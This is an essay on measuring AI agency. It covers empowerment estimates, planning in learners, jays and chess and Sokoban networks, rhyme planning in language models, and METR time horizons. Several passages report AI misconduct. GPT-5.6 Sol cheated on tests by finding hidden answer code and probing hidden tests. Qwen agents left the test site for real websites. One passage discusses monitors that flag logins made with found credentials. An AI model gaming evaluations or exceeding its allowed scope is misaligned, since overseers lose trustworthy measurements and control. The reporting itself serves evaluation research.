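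EELMA measures the information in the actions an agent actually chooses, whereas empowerment in the original sense is based on the choices that would carry the most information. EELMA's estimates can therefore reflect skill. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason before acting, the estimate fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid game and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, although the agents had the same moves available. They also compared the information in an agent's choices with the theoretical maximum, and found that agents fell further below it as boxes or disks were added. This comparison seems especially useful because it separates how well an agent uses its opportunities from how many it has.

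But the change also means that a decisive agent can get a low score. Wilson and colleagues note that an agent that always goes for the cheese has no empowerment if one counts only what it will actually do. Similarly, if an agent on the open grid always steps straight to its goal, its steps carry 2.32 bits when researchers choose the goal at random from the five squares within reach, but none when they give it the same goal every time, though it is equally capable in both cases. Song and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their agents many different goals, but as a result, scores are comparable only between agents that received the same mixture of tasks.

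They next tested four models on WebArena, a benchmark in which agents use copies of real websites. On three of the four kinds of site, agents with higher estimates also earned more reward, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. On the shopping site, the two were not clearly related, perhaps because the agents could find the right pages but reasoned incorrectly about prices. Across all the sites combined, the correlation was 0.39, compared with −0.04 to 0.16 for simpler measures of how varied an agent's behaviour was.

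One model, Qwen, did badly on tasks involving a copy of Reddit but scored fairly high. In 40% of its runs it left the test site for outside websites, including the real Reddit, where it could reach many pages useless for its task. In τ-bench, a test of customer service with software tools, three sizes of Qwen ranked as expected on airline tasks, although three models would fall into the right order by chance one time in six. On retail tasks, where the models succeeded only 3% to 7% of the time, the order reversed. The smaller models invented invalid commands and got back varied error messages, which counted as influence over what they saw.

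Song and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure does not capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions, so it would leave out most of what the AI models achieved in the persuasion experiments, since the models never observed whether anyone donated.

The measure may be more useful for detecting when an agent gains access to something. In one test, agents had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in to a shop's administration panel. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details averaged 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. True mutual information cannot be negative on average, so the second figure reflects error in the approximation. The software was given no information that logging in was important, which suggests that a monitor could flag such steps without a list of what to look for. However, it would flag authorised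 logins as readily as those made with stolen passwords, so someone would still have to check whether each login was authorised.

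## Planning as a mark of agency

An agent with high empowerment can bring about many outcomes, but it may choose among them without considering what comes later. A system rates higher on Dung's planning dimension the further ahead it can plan. He thinks planning adds to agency because it helps a system act on its long-term goals and makes it less dependent on its present situation.

The word "planning" covers several abilities. Suppose a woman moves a chicken from the freezer to the fridge on Monday night. She may do this because it has led to good dinners in the past, without thinking about Tuesday. She may imagine Tuesday evening with a thawed chicken and with a frozen one, and prefer the thawed one. Or she may have promised on Sunday to cook chicken for a friend, so she only has to work out how to get it ready.

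These explanations match different accounts of planning. Butlin and Dung start from sensitivity to instrumental value, which the woman could have by habit. Many reinforcement learning researchers use "planning" to mean a search through represented futures, like her imagined Tuesdays. The philosopher Michael Bratman emphasised plans as stable commitments, like her promise, that limit what an agent later considers.

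### Habit and foresight in a maze

Dung's minimum condition for planning is a learned sensitivity to instrumental value. He expects all mammals and many other animals to have it and, like Butlin, says that reinforcement learning systems have it.

This requires little foresight, as a simple maze shows. At a fork, turning left scores one point and ends the run. Turning right scores nothing but leads to a room with a lever, and pressing the lever scores ten points. With a discount of 0.9 per step, turning right is worth 9, the same as taking the key in the earlier game.

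A model-free learner, such as DQN, stores a value for each action in each place. After enough runs, it has a value of 1 for left, 9 for right and 10 for the lever, and at the fork it picks the action with the larger value. A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and the reward for each outcome. At the fork, it uses this to work out that right leads to the lever, which gives a reward of 10, and that the route is therefore worth 9. Both learners turn right every time, so an observer could not tell them apart.

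Then an experimenter puts each learner directly into the room, where it presses the lever until it learns that the lever now gives no reward. Back at the fork, the model-based learner recalculates the value of turning right as 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 and turns left. The model-free learner also has a value of zero for the lever, but its value for turning right is still 9, so it turns right. It can correct this value only by making the trip again. If each trip halves the value, it falls to 4.5, 2.25, 1.125 and then 0.56, so the learner makes four wasted trips before it turns left.

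Psychologists use the same idea to study animals. In an outcome-devaluation experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less attractive while the lever is out of reach, for example by letting the rat eat its fill. When the rat gets the lever back, pressing it delivers no food, so the rat cannot learn from eating that the food is now less appealing. A rat that presses less than before seems to be using what it knows about the food, while one that presses just as much is probably acting from habit. Dung cites work by Adams and Dickinson (1981) as an example of the method, and says it is unclear how many animals have the more flexible kind of control.

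People have habits of this kind too. William James described absent-minded people who went upstairs to dress for dinner and ended up in bed. Likewise, the woman might take out the chicken from habit even though her friend has just become a vegetarian.

A learner can pass a devaluation test without looking ahead at the moment of choice. Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, describe learners that store past events in order and replay them to update the learners' stored values. If the maze learner found the lever worthless and then replayed its memory of turning right, its value for turning right would fall before it reached the fork again. It would then turn left just by comparing two stored numbers.

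### Planning without representing the future

The model-free learner meets Dung's minimum because it gives up one point now and gets ten later. But it has no representation of the lever when it turns right.

Monte Carlo control, a method Butlin discusses, uses even less information about what actions lead to. The system follows a fixed set of choices many times and averages the total reward that came after each one. It then switches to the choices with higher averages and repeats. In the maze, it would learn that turning right is followed by more reward than turning left, without recording that right leads to the room. Butlin still counts the system as an agent, because where its actions led affected its rewards and so shaped its behaviour.

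It is odd to call this planning, and Dung's condition also does not count the planning of some systems that clearly do plan. Butlin notes that in reinforcement learning, "planning" refers to a problem in which the programmer supplies a model of the environment and the system uses it to find the best course of action. Dung holds that sensitivity to instrumental value adds to agency only if the system can learn it. A chess program that searches millions of positions, using rules and a scoring formula that its programmer wrote, would therefore get no credit for planning, while the Monte Carlo learner would get some.

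Dung justifies the learning requirement by arguing that planning has to be flexible to add to agency. But the chess program is already flexible in an important way, since it can find a good move in a position that neither it nor its programmer has seen before. The requirement fits better under autonomy, where Dretske used it to explain how behaviour can be a system's own.

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes a much stricter condition for agency. It holds that the essential property of an agent is the ability to model what would happen if it acted in one way or another. Only the model-based maze learner has this ability, so the model-free learner wouldn't be an agent, although the two behaved identically until the lever changed. This condition seems too strict for agency in general, but it is close to what most people mean by planning. A better minimum for planning would be that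 a system represents at least one possible result of an action and uses this representation when choosing what to do.

Dung treats the difference between the two learners as one of goal-directedness, and he counts model-based choice as a high level of it. Both learners seek the same reward over the same number of steps, so they could get the same rating for planning, and that rating alone would not show that one of them can look ahead.

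### Does looking ahead amount to acting for reasons?

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that systems that use a model to search forward can reasonably be said to act for reasons. As Dung summarises the argument, a model-based system represents which states its actions are likely to lead to and how valuable those states are, and chooses on that basis. These are facts that count in favour of its actions, given its goals. The system acts on its representation of such facts, so it acts for reasons.

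The maze example makes this plausible. When the lever stops giving rewards, the model-based learner changes direction because of what it represents about the lever. The lever also explains the model-free learner's preference for turning right, but only because it shaped that preference in the past.

Dung replies that Butlin has described only goal-directed control. On the traditional view, a reason must be a reason for the agent, not just for some process inside it. When someone picks up a cup, for instance, her brain may calculate where different arm movements would lead, but she isn't conscious of these calculations and can't reflect on them. If representing outcomes and choosing between them were enough for acting for a reason, she would be making each small adjustment of her arm for a reason.

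He therefore suggests two further abilities that together would be enough for acting for reasons. The first is having beliefs that the system can combine with one another and with different desires, and revise in response to evidence. The second is recognising its reasons as reasons, and endorsing or rejecting them. He thinks some current or near-future model-based systems might have such beliefs. He leaves open whether there are less sophisticated ways of acting for reasons.

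The arm example shows that Butlin's condition is too weak to capture the reasons a person could give if asked why she did something. But the ability to reflect on reasons seems too much to demand in every case. A three-year-old who drags a chair to the cupboard to reach the biscuits has a reason for moving the chair, whether or not she can think about it as a reason. Butlin assumes that agency comes in a range of forms, so he can accept that adults often act for reasons in a richer sense. The disagreement is then mostly about how much of that range the phrase "acting for reasons" should cover.

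### Plans as commitments

The model-based learner can work out its route again at each step, but people often settle on a plan and stop comparing it with the alternatives. *Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a conference abstract that criticises Bratman's theory, attributes to him the claims that an intention ends deliberation and that it turns the agent's attention from what to achieve to how to achieve it. Once the woman has decided on chicken, she stops considering fish and starts thinking about the oven. If a colleague invites her to the cinema on Tuesday, she can refuse without weighing the film against the dinner.

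Commitments allow an agent to finish things. A robot halfway between two charging stations of almost equal value may turn back again and again until its battery runs out, if it recalculates at every step and its estimates keep changing slightly. A robot that commits to one station will reach it. Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, points out that as a system's ways of choosing become more complex, one of its actions is more likely to undermine what another was meant to achieve. He treats mechanisms that prevent this as a dimension of agency in their own right, and stable plans seem to be one such mechanism.

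The abstract's objection to Bratman comes from model-based reinforcement learning, which treats planning as simulating the outcomes of future decisions. In multi-stage experiments, people's first choices often reflect both the chance of reaching each later stage and the rewards available there. If people decide by simulating whole sequences, then planning is part of deliberation and doesn't begin after it. They also choose ends and means together, because the value of an end depends on what it takes to reach it.

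This objection is right about many decisions. The woman may have chosen chicken partly because she already had some in the freezer. But the objection concerns how she decided on Sunday, and much of what Bratman described comes after the decision. Simulation alone doesn't explain why she doesn't reconsider on Monday. She may plan by simulation and then stick to the result, so the two accounts are compatible on this point.

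Commitment also differs from looking far ahead. A program could simulate a hundred steps, take one, and then start again from nothing, without committing to anything. More commitment is not always better, since the woman should reconsider if her friend falls ill.

### Breakfast for jays

Dung's example of an intelligent animal that plans is the scrub jay, a member of the crow family that hides food and retrieves it later. *Episodic memory in animals?* (Zentall, 2025) describes the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, which holds that only humans can act to meet a future need that they don't have at the time. In 2007, Caroline Raby and colleagues published two experiments that seemed to contradict this hypothesis.

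*Bird-brained jays can plan for the future* (Yong, 2008) describes an experiment in which researchers kept eight jays in cages with a room at each end. Each morning, after a night without food, a jay spent two hours in one of the end rooms. One room always had breakfast and the other never did. In the evenings, the jays got powdered pine nuts, which they couldn't store. After each jay had spent three mornings in each room, the researchers gave the jays whole pine nuts in the evening and let them hide the nuts in either room. The jays hid three times as many in the room without breakfast.

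The jays might simply have associated that room with hunger, so Raby's team ran a second experiment in which the birds got breakfast in both rooms, peanuts in one and dog kibble in the other. The jays preferred to hide each food in the room where it wasn't usually served.

One alternative explanation is that jays learn when they recover their food. A jay that finds its hidden nuts useful remembers hiding them and becomes more likely to hide nuts there again. Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021), in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future*, explain that this can't account for Raby's results because the jays had only one opportunity to hide food, so they had never recovered any from those rooms.

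The psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested another explanation, that jays tend to hide each food where they haven't been finding it. This would spread out their food and protect it from thieves without requiring any thought about tomorrow. Wild American crows do something similar when they carry walnuts up to two kilometres from the tree before hiding them.

Brea and colleagues simulated a third possibility, in which a bird becomes more inclined to hide a food where it has been hungry for it. This could explain both experiments, because a jay in the room without breakfast is hungry for everything, while a jay that has just eaten peanuts may still want kibble. Jays also hide stones when they have no suitable food, which suggests that the urge to hide things doesn't always depend on expecting to eat them.

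Their model combined hunger, memory of hidden food and model-free learning, and they compared it with 28 published experiments on jays and related birds. The simulations reproduced the main statistical results about half the time with groups of the original size, and 85% to 90% of the time with groups ten times larger. A rival model that planned by replaying past events did no better. However, the researchers adjusted the model separately for each experiment, and versions with one setting for all 28 failed to capture how much the results varied. They showed that jays could do these things without looking ahead, but did not rule out that they do look ahead.

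Amodio and colleagues tried to test planning against Shettleworth's explanation directly. Eurasian jays visited three compartments in turn over nine days, while the food alternated daily between peanuts and macadamia nuts. A jay might find peanuts in compartment A on day 1, macadamias on day 4 and peanuts again on day 7. If it tends to even out supplies, as Shettleworth suggested, it should hide macadamias in A, because it has found them there less often. If it has worked out the pattern, it will expect macadamias on day 10 and should hide peanuts.

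The jays did neither. What they hid depended on the bird and the type of food, but not on the compartment. Only six birds took part, and of these, one hid nothing and another hid a single nut. The researchers thought the pattern might have been too difficult, so they ran a simpler version in which food was either present or absent, but that supported neither explanation. Jays may plan in easier situations, but Raby's results could still be explained without planning.

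Dung can keep the scrub jay as an example even if the sceptics are right about Raby's experiments. In another study that Brea and colleagues simulated, jays could hide worms in only one of two trays. For some birds, the experimenter moved the worms to the other tray before the jays came back. After this happened twice, those birds preferred to hide worms in the tray where they had found them. They had learned that one hiding place led to food and the other did not, which is all that Dung's minimum requires. Raby's experiments matter mainly for the stricter view that the jays must represent tomorrow's breakfast.

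### Does a longer horizon mean more agency?

A system ranks higher on Dung's scale the further ahead it can plan. But in a simple learner, an engineer can extend the horizon by changing one number. With a discount of 0.9, the maze learner will pass up the single point for ten points up to 21 steps away. With a discount of 0.99, the limit is 229 steps. The change gives distant rewards more weight, but doesn't make the learner any better at working out what its actions lead to.

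Under the definition of planning that Dung takes from Chan and colleagues, an agent can score well by making decisions that depend on one another or by making predictions over a long period. An agent can do one without the other. A man who buries a time capsule for his grandchildren may be thinking fifty years ahead, but he makes only one decision. A chess player who considers five moves may be thinking about the next ten minutes, but each move depends on the ones before it.

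A rat and a forestry program illustrate the difficulty of treating planning as a mark of agency. The rat never looks more than a minute ahead, but it finds another way when someone blocks a corridor, and it stops working for food it no longer wants. The program learned in a simulator to plant oaks and fell them eighty years later. Its engineers then froze its policy, which depends only on the date. When disease kills the young trees, the program continues thinning and fertilising as if they were alive.

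Measured by horizon alone, the program is far better at planning, yet the rat seems to be much more of an agent. Dung's reasons for valuing planning help explain why. He says that planning frees a system from its immediate inputs, but the program is so free of them that it ignores even those that should change its plan. Looking further ahead adds to agency when the agent can still revise its plan along the way.

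Dung could reply that the rat gets credit on other dimensions, since it continues to learn and can adjust when the value of food changes. This is a good reason to keep the dimensions separate, but it also means that a long planning horizon alone is a poor measure of how much of an agent something is. It would help to record how far ahead a system looks, how many dependent decisions it can handle, and how well it revises a plan when something unexpected happens.

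### Goal complexity

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't use planning as a dimension of agency. They observe that some definitions of AI agents emphasise long-term planning, while others require only that a system meet its designer's objectives, however long that takes. They propose that goal complexity is more important, because more capable agents can pursue more complex goals. Choosing an interest rate for a national economy, for example, is a more complex goal than switching off a light.

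| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| GC.0 | It pursues no goal, so it is not an agent. |
| GC.1 | It pursues a single goal fairly directly. |
| GC.2 | It pursues a single goal through a more complex sequence of actions. |
| GC.3 | It breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly. |
| GC.4 | It breaks a complex goal into many subgoals, some of them difficult, and must balance and order them to succeed. |
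| GC.5 | It can do all of this, generate new goals without limit and interpret vague objectives. |

The number of steps in a plan is one part of complexity, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest using it as an approximate measure. But a goal can also be complex because it involves many choices at each step, conflicting aims, conditions the agent must not violate, or circumstances that keep changing. Complexity therefore covers some of what a measure of horizon misses. If the forestry program's single aim is growing timber, it would get only GC.2 despite its eighty-year schedule.

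Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings of real systems show how far goal complexity and planning can diverge. AlphaGo gets GC.2 because all its moves serve the single goal of winning, while ChatGPT-3.5 gets GC.3 because it responds sensibly to many complicated requests. Yet AlphaGo simulates how a game might continue before it moves, which Dung considers enough to show that it can plan. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that ChatGPT-3.5 lacks the active reasoning needed to break down sufficiently complex requests. AlphaGo would surely rank higher on a scale of planning. A Waymo car gets GC.4 because it balances safety, speed and comfort while it chooses a route and avoids obstacles, even though a typical trip is short.

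The levels also depend on how an evaluator describes a system's goals. Winning at Go involves capturing stones, defending territory and deciding which part of the board to play in first. If these count as subgoals that AlphaGo has to balance, GC.4 would look reasonable. Similarly, the car could be rated GC.2 if it is described as pursuing a single goal, delivering its passenger safely, through a complex sequence of actions. To apply the scale consistently, evaluators would need a rule for when a step towards a goal counts as a subgoal.

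GC.5 introduces another property, because generating one's own goals is different from handling complicated goals set by others. A person who decides on a whim to learn the ukulele has chosen a new but fairly simple goal, while an air traffic controller handles a very complex goal that somebody else set. The source of a system's goals belongs under autonomy, along with the origin of its behaviour.

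Goal complexity is most useful for describing how demanding a task is, while planning concerns how a system decides what to do. If AlphaGo's developers also required it to win each game in under ten minutes, its goal would become more complex, but it might look fewer moves ahead to save time.

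## How far AI systems plan

AlphaGo looks ahead using Monte Carlo tree search, which its engineers programmed into it, so nobody has to infer from its play that it plans. The search starts from the current position and tries out a line of play on a stored copy of the board, favouring moves that look promising. When it reaches a position it has not examined, it estimates the chance of winning from there and uses this to update the average score of every move that led to it. AlphaGo repeats this many times, then plays the move it has explored most.

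Suppose the program first estimates a 60% chance of winning if it captures a stone and a 50% chance if it plays a quiet move elsewhere. It then explores the capture three times and finds strong replies that leave it with chances of 30%, 20% and 30%. The average of the four estimates for the capture is 35%, so the search turns to the quiet move. The program has changed its choice because of replies that nobody has played. An engineer could confirm this by overwriting the estimate for one of those future positions and watching the averages change.

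This evidence is conclusive, but it is available only when a programmer wrote look-ahead into the system. Strong play alone does not show that a system plans. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a tree search with a neural network that suggests moves. With the search switched off, the network examines each position once and still plays at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. It may only recognise what good moves look like, or it may have learned to look ahead without being programmed to.

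### Future moves inside a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, searched Leela's network for signs of moves it had not yet made. They started with 900,000 puzzles, removed those a weaker version of Leela could solve, and kept only those Leela got right, which left 22,500. In one puzzle, white gives up a knight, black takes it, and white's rook then delivers checkmate. The researchers wanted to know whether the network represents the rook move when it chooses the knight move.

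The network keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. The researchers ran it on a puzzle, then on a slightly altered version of the position. They chose a change that affected Leela's output much more than the weaker network's. Then, using a technique called activation patching, they copied the numbers for one square from the second run into the first and checked whether the network still found the right move.

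In one layer of the network, copying the square where the later piece would land reduced the probability of the correct first move by an average amount equivalent to a fall from 50% to 13%. The most important of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move landed, had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that carried information from the later landing square back to the first one. This connection is a single number among about 1.5 million of its kind. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting it to zero had an effect at least as large as lowering the probability of the best move from 50% to 18%. They also trained a probe, a small program that reads information from a network's internal activity, and it identified the best move two turns ahead (the same player's next move) with 92% accuracy.

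These results show that the network looks ahead in some positions, but not how often it does so, because the researchers deliberately chose puzzles where look-ahead would be useful. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, but that its look-ahead varied greatly between positions.

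A network can also look ahead without acting on what it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on what it calls "forgotten" puzzles to find out whether look-ahead had failed or been overridden. It concludes that learned priors, the network's general preferences about moves, can override look-ahead. Detecting a future move with a probe therefore does not show that the move influenced the choice.

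Interfering with a stored move mostly made Leela play worse. This shows that the network depended on the information, but many kinds of damage make a system play worse. Inserting a different plan and seeing the system carry it out would be more convincing evidence of planning.

### Changing a plan in Sokoban

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can leave a box stuck in a corner and make the puzzle unsolvable.

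The network learned by model-free reinforcement learning. Bush and colleagues nevertheless asked whether it had learned to plan, which they took to mean forming plans, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and being influenced by them when acting.

The researchers first trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes were far more accurate when given the network's internal activity than when given the board alone. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

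They then built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the network took the short route. The researchers added the pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. With these changes in the network's third layer, the player took the long route and solved the level 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% when they added random patterns of similar strength. When they changed the planned route of a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. The network was carrying out the plan the researchers had given it, rather than just playing worse.

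The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists mostly of examples. In one example, the arrows first trace an obvious route that turns out to be blocked, then change to a longer route that works. Making the player stand still for five steps also improved the plans, as one would expect if the network were still searching.

This result makes the contrast between the two maze learners less clear. "Model-free" describes what engineers built into a system, and a system without a built-in model can still learn to predict what its actions will lead to. The researchers knew which predictions would be useful in Sokoban and where on the grid to look for them, but it is much harder to know what to look for in a language model.

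### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Planning is easier to look for in rhyming verse because the rhyme is an obvious thing to plan for. Suppose the first line of a couplet ends in "night". A language model could improvise the second line and find a rhyme at the end, or it could choose "light" first and write a line that leads to it.

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers reported evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the last word of a line of poetry before writing the line. They identified features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular words or ideas. In their most telling experiment, described in *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), they suppressed the features for the planned word and activated those for another. This changed the line only when they did it at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. If the model were improvising, one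 would expect the change to work best just before the final word.

Several studies from 2026 looked for the same thing in models that anyone can download. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that probes could read the rhyme at the line break, and that this ability emerged in larger models. On its own, this is fairly weak evidence of planning, because the word that sets the rhyme has only just appeared. A model could keep track of that word's sound without having chosen a word to match it.

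In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features in Qwen3 models at the end of the first line and steered the models towards another rhyme. The models with 8 to 14 billion parameters then ended the second line with the new rhyme.

A further test checked whether the model had chosen the words in between to lead to that rhyme. *What's the plan?* (2026) calls this backward planning, as when a model that is going to answer "elephant" writes "an" before it. Forward planning is representing the target in advance. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from lines written with and without steering, and had the model fill it in. The steered model was equally likely to produce the new rhyme in either kind of line, so the words written with steering did not make that rhyme more likely. Without steering, the model restored the original rhyme almost every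 time in its original line, but only about 60% of the time in the steered one. This suggests that the original wording had suited the original rhyme better.

The evidence for forward planning is stronger than the evidence for backward planning. A speaker may know that she will finish with a certain joke and still improvise everything before it. She is planning forward, because she has a future event in mind, but not backward, because her present choices don't yet serve that event. Choosing present actions for the sake of later outcomes requires both kinds of planning.

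The studies also disagree. *What's the plan?* reports evidence of planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, some much smaller than the models Hanna and Ameisen could steer. *Planning or Improvisation?* could not redirect the rhyme in any of the open models it tested. When a word's features were activated throughout the line, the word appeared in 1,545 lines and was the first word in 1,540 of them. However, the paper's method identifies features that cause a model to write a particular word, so it could miss a plan stored in some other form.

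### Planning problems

Even the positive results show planning only for a word less than a line ahead. Researchers test whether language models can produce longer plans by giving them problems and checking the answers.

Blocksworld is a standard example of a planning problem. If block C is on block B and the goal is to put A on B, a planner has to move C first, although the goal doesn't mention C. The problem lists every available action, the conditions for using it and its effects, so a program can check every step of a proposed plan.

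Early language models were very bad at planning. Many studies tested them on PlanBench, whose Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and can be solved in 16 steps or fewer. When researchers replaced the names of objects and actions with meaningless ones, which leaves the logic unchanged, the models failed almost completely. Many researchers concluded that language models could not plan and were imitating plans they had read.

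Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, show that this conclusion is out of date. They created 360 new problems in eight domains, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld and some plans of more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, so they could not use another program to solve the problems. The researchers also tested three classical planners, which are programs built to search for valid sequences of actions. The table gives the number of problems each system solved, including models added in a 2026 revision.

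| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved slightly more problems than the best classical planner. With random names, it solved only 14 fewer than with the original ones. Its written reasoning showed that it sometimes recognised a domain by its structure despite the random names, for example identifying a puzzle about pushing things around a grid as Sokoban. It did this in four domains. But its total fell by seven in those four domains and by seven in the four it never recognised, so recognition doesn't seem to explain its success.

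The comparison with classical planners is somewhat uneven. The classical planners had half an hour and a modest amount of memory for each problem, and often finished within seconds on one processor, while the language models needed large clusters of specialised chips. The language models could also return invalid plans, which the researchers discarded. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025), which tested nine models in five domains, had concluded that language models needed to be combined with classical planners to perform consistently.

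A long plan does not always require much foresight. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. This method works for any number of blocks and does not require comparing possible futures. The models did best in domains with repetitive patterns of action. In Sokoban, where a bad push can be irreversible, Gemini solved 15 of 45 problems and the best classical planner solved 22.

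These tests show that a system can work out a valid sequence of dependent steps when someone has told it exactly what every action does. They do not show how it found the sequence, or whether it could find one if it had to discover the effects of its actions as it went.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon comes closer to ordinary work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent is predicted to complete at a given success rate. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR has people with relevant skills attempt them, runs each agent on each task several times, and fits this curve to the results:

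p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 1/2.

In METR's January 2026 update, GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes. GPT-5's horizon had been 138 minutes on the earlier set of tasks, before METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. METR had human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks estimated to take at least eight hours.

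In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had made its curves too shallow. According to METR's analysis from that month, the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 then had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's confidence interval for that model as 5 to 66 hours.

In May, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. Only five of the 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

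The figures also depend heavily on the success rate required. On the earlier tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes. If it had the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of human work, its chance of completing a task of t minutes would be 0.5^(t/289), which gives an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. METR's figure was only 27 minutes. The gap is smaller for GPT-5, based on the METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

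| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant failure rate | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

The 50% horizon more than doubled from one model to the next, but the 80% horizon barely changed, so someone who needed reliable work would have seen little progress.

Part of the gap may come from the choice of curve. METR says that a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. For recent models, other reasonable curves raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Doubling the 27-minute horizon would give 54 minutes, which is still well below 93 minutes.

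GPT-5.6 Sol raised a different problem in June 2026, because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task it found hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated three values for its 50% horizon:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
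| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

METR's more recent evaluations also use other kinds of task. Its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five tasks, including one about judging conceptual arguments. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a further update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful.

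### Does task length measure planning?

Completing one of METR's long tasks is some evidence of planning, because it involves many decisions that depend on one another. METR excludes long tasks that can be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. Its typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

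But an agent can handle dependent decisions without looking far ahead. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Greater reliability alone could lengthen horizons substantially. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from errors has an even chance of completing 69 steps. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% per step would extend that to 693 steps, even if it looked no further ahead than before.

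Knowledge also affects how well agents do on long tasks. Agents work faster than people partly because they look up less and often write a program in one go. A programmer who remembers how to build something has less to plan than one who must work it out. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. If its failures came from random slips that accumulated over time, we would expect more tasks with mixed results. It seems more likely that some tasks needed knowledge or skills that it lacked, although some could also have needed more foresight than others.

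A few tasks of one kind can greatly change a model's measured horizon. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from nearly 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of a handful of tasks about optimising AI systems, at which the model was especially good. Horizons also vary greatly between fields. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limitations, METR reported that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, partly because models have poor visual perception. Errors in perception can make a good plan fail, so a short horizon doesn't show that a system plans badly.

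Perhaps the most serious difficulty is that a lack of foresight seldom hurts performance on METR's tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work. The tasks involve no other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes. An agent can therefore try something, read the error message and try again. In Sokoban, the same approach would soon leave a box stuck in a corner. Trial and error is useful and can support planning, but it can also replace it.

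The time horizon can also miss planning. In some tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol made an early submission containing code that would reveal information about the hidden tests. This looks like planning, since the information is useful only for a later submission. METR's standard method counts the attempt as a failure. That is sensible for measuring whether the model can do the work as instructed, but the attempt may have involved more planning than an honest success.

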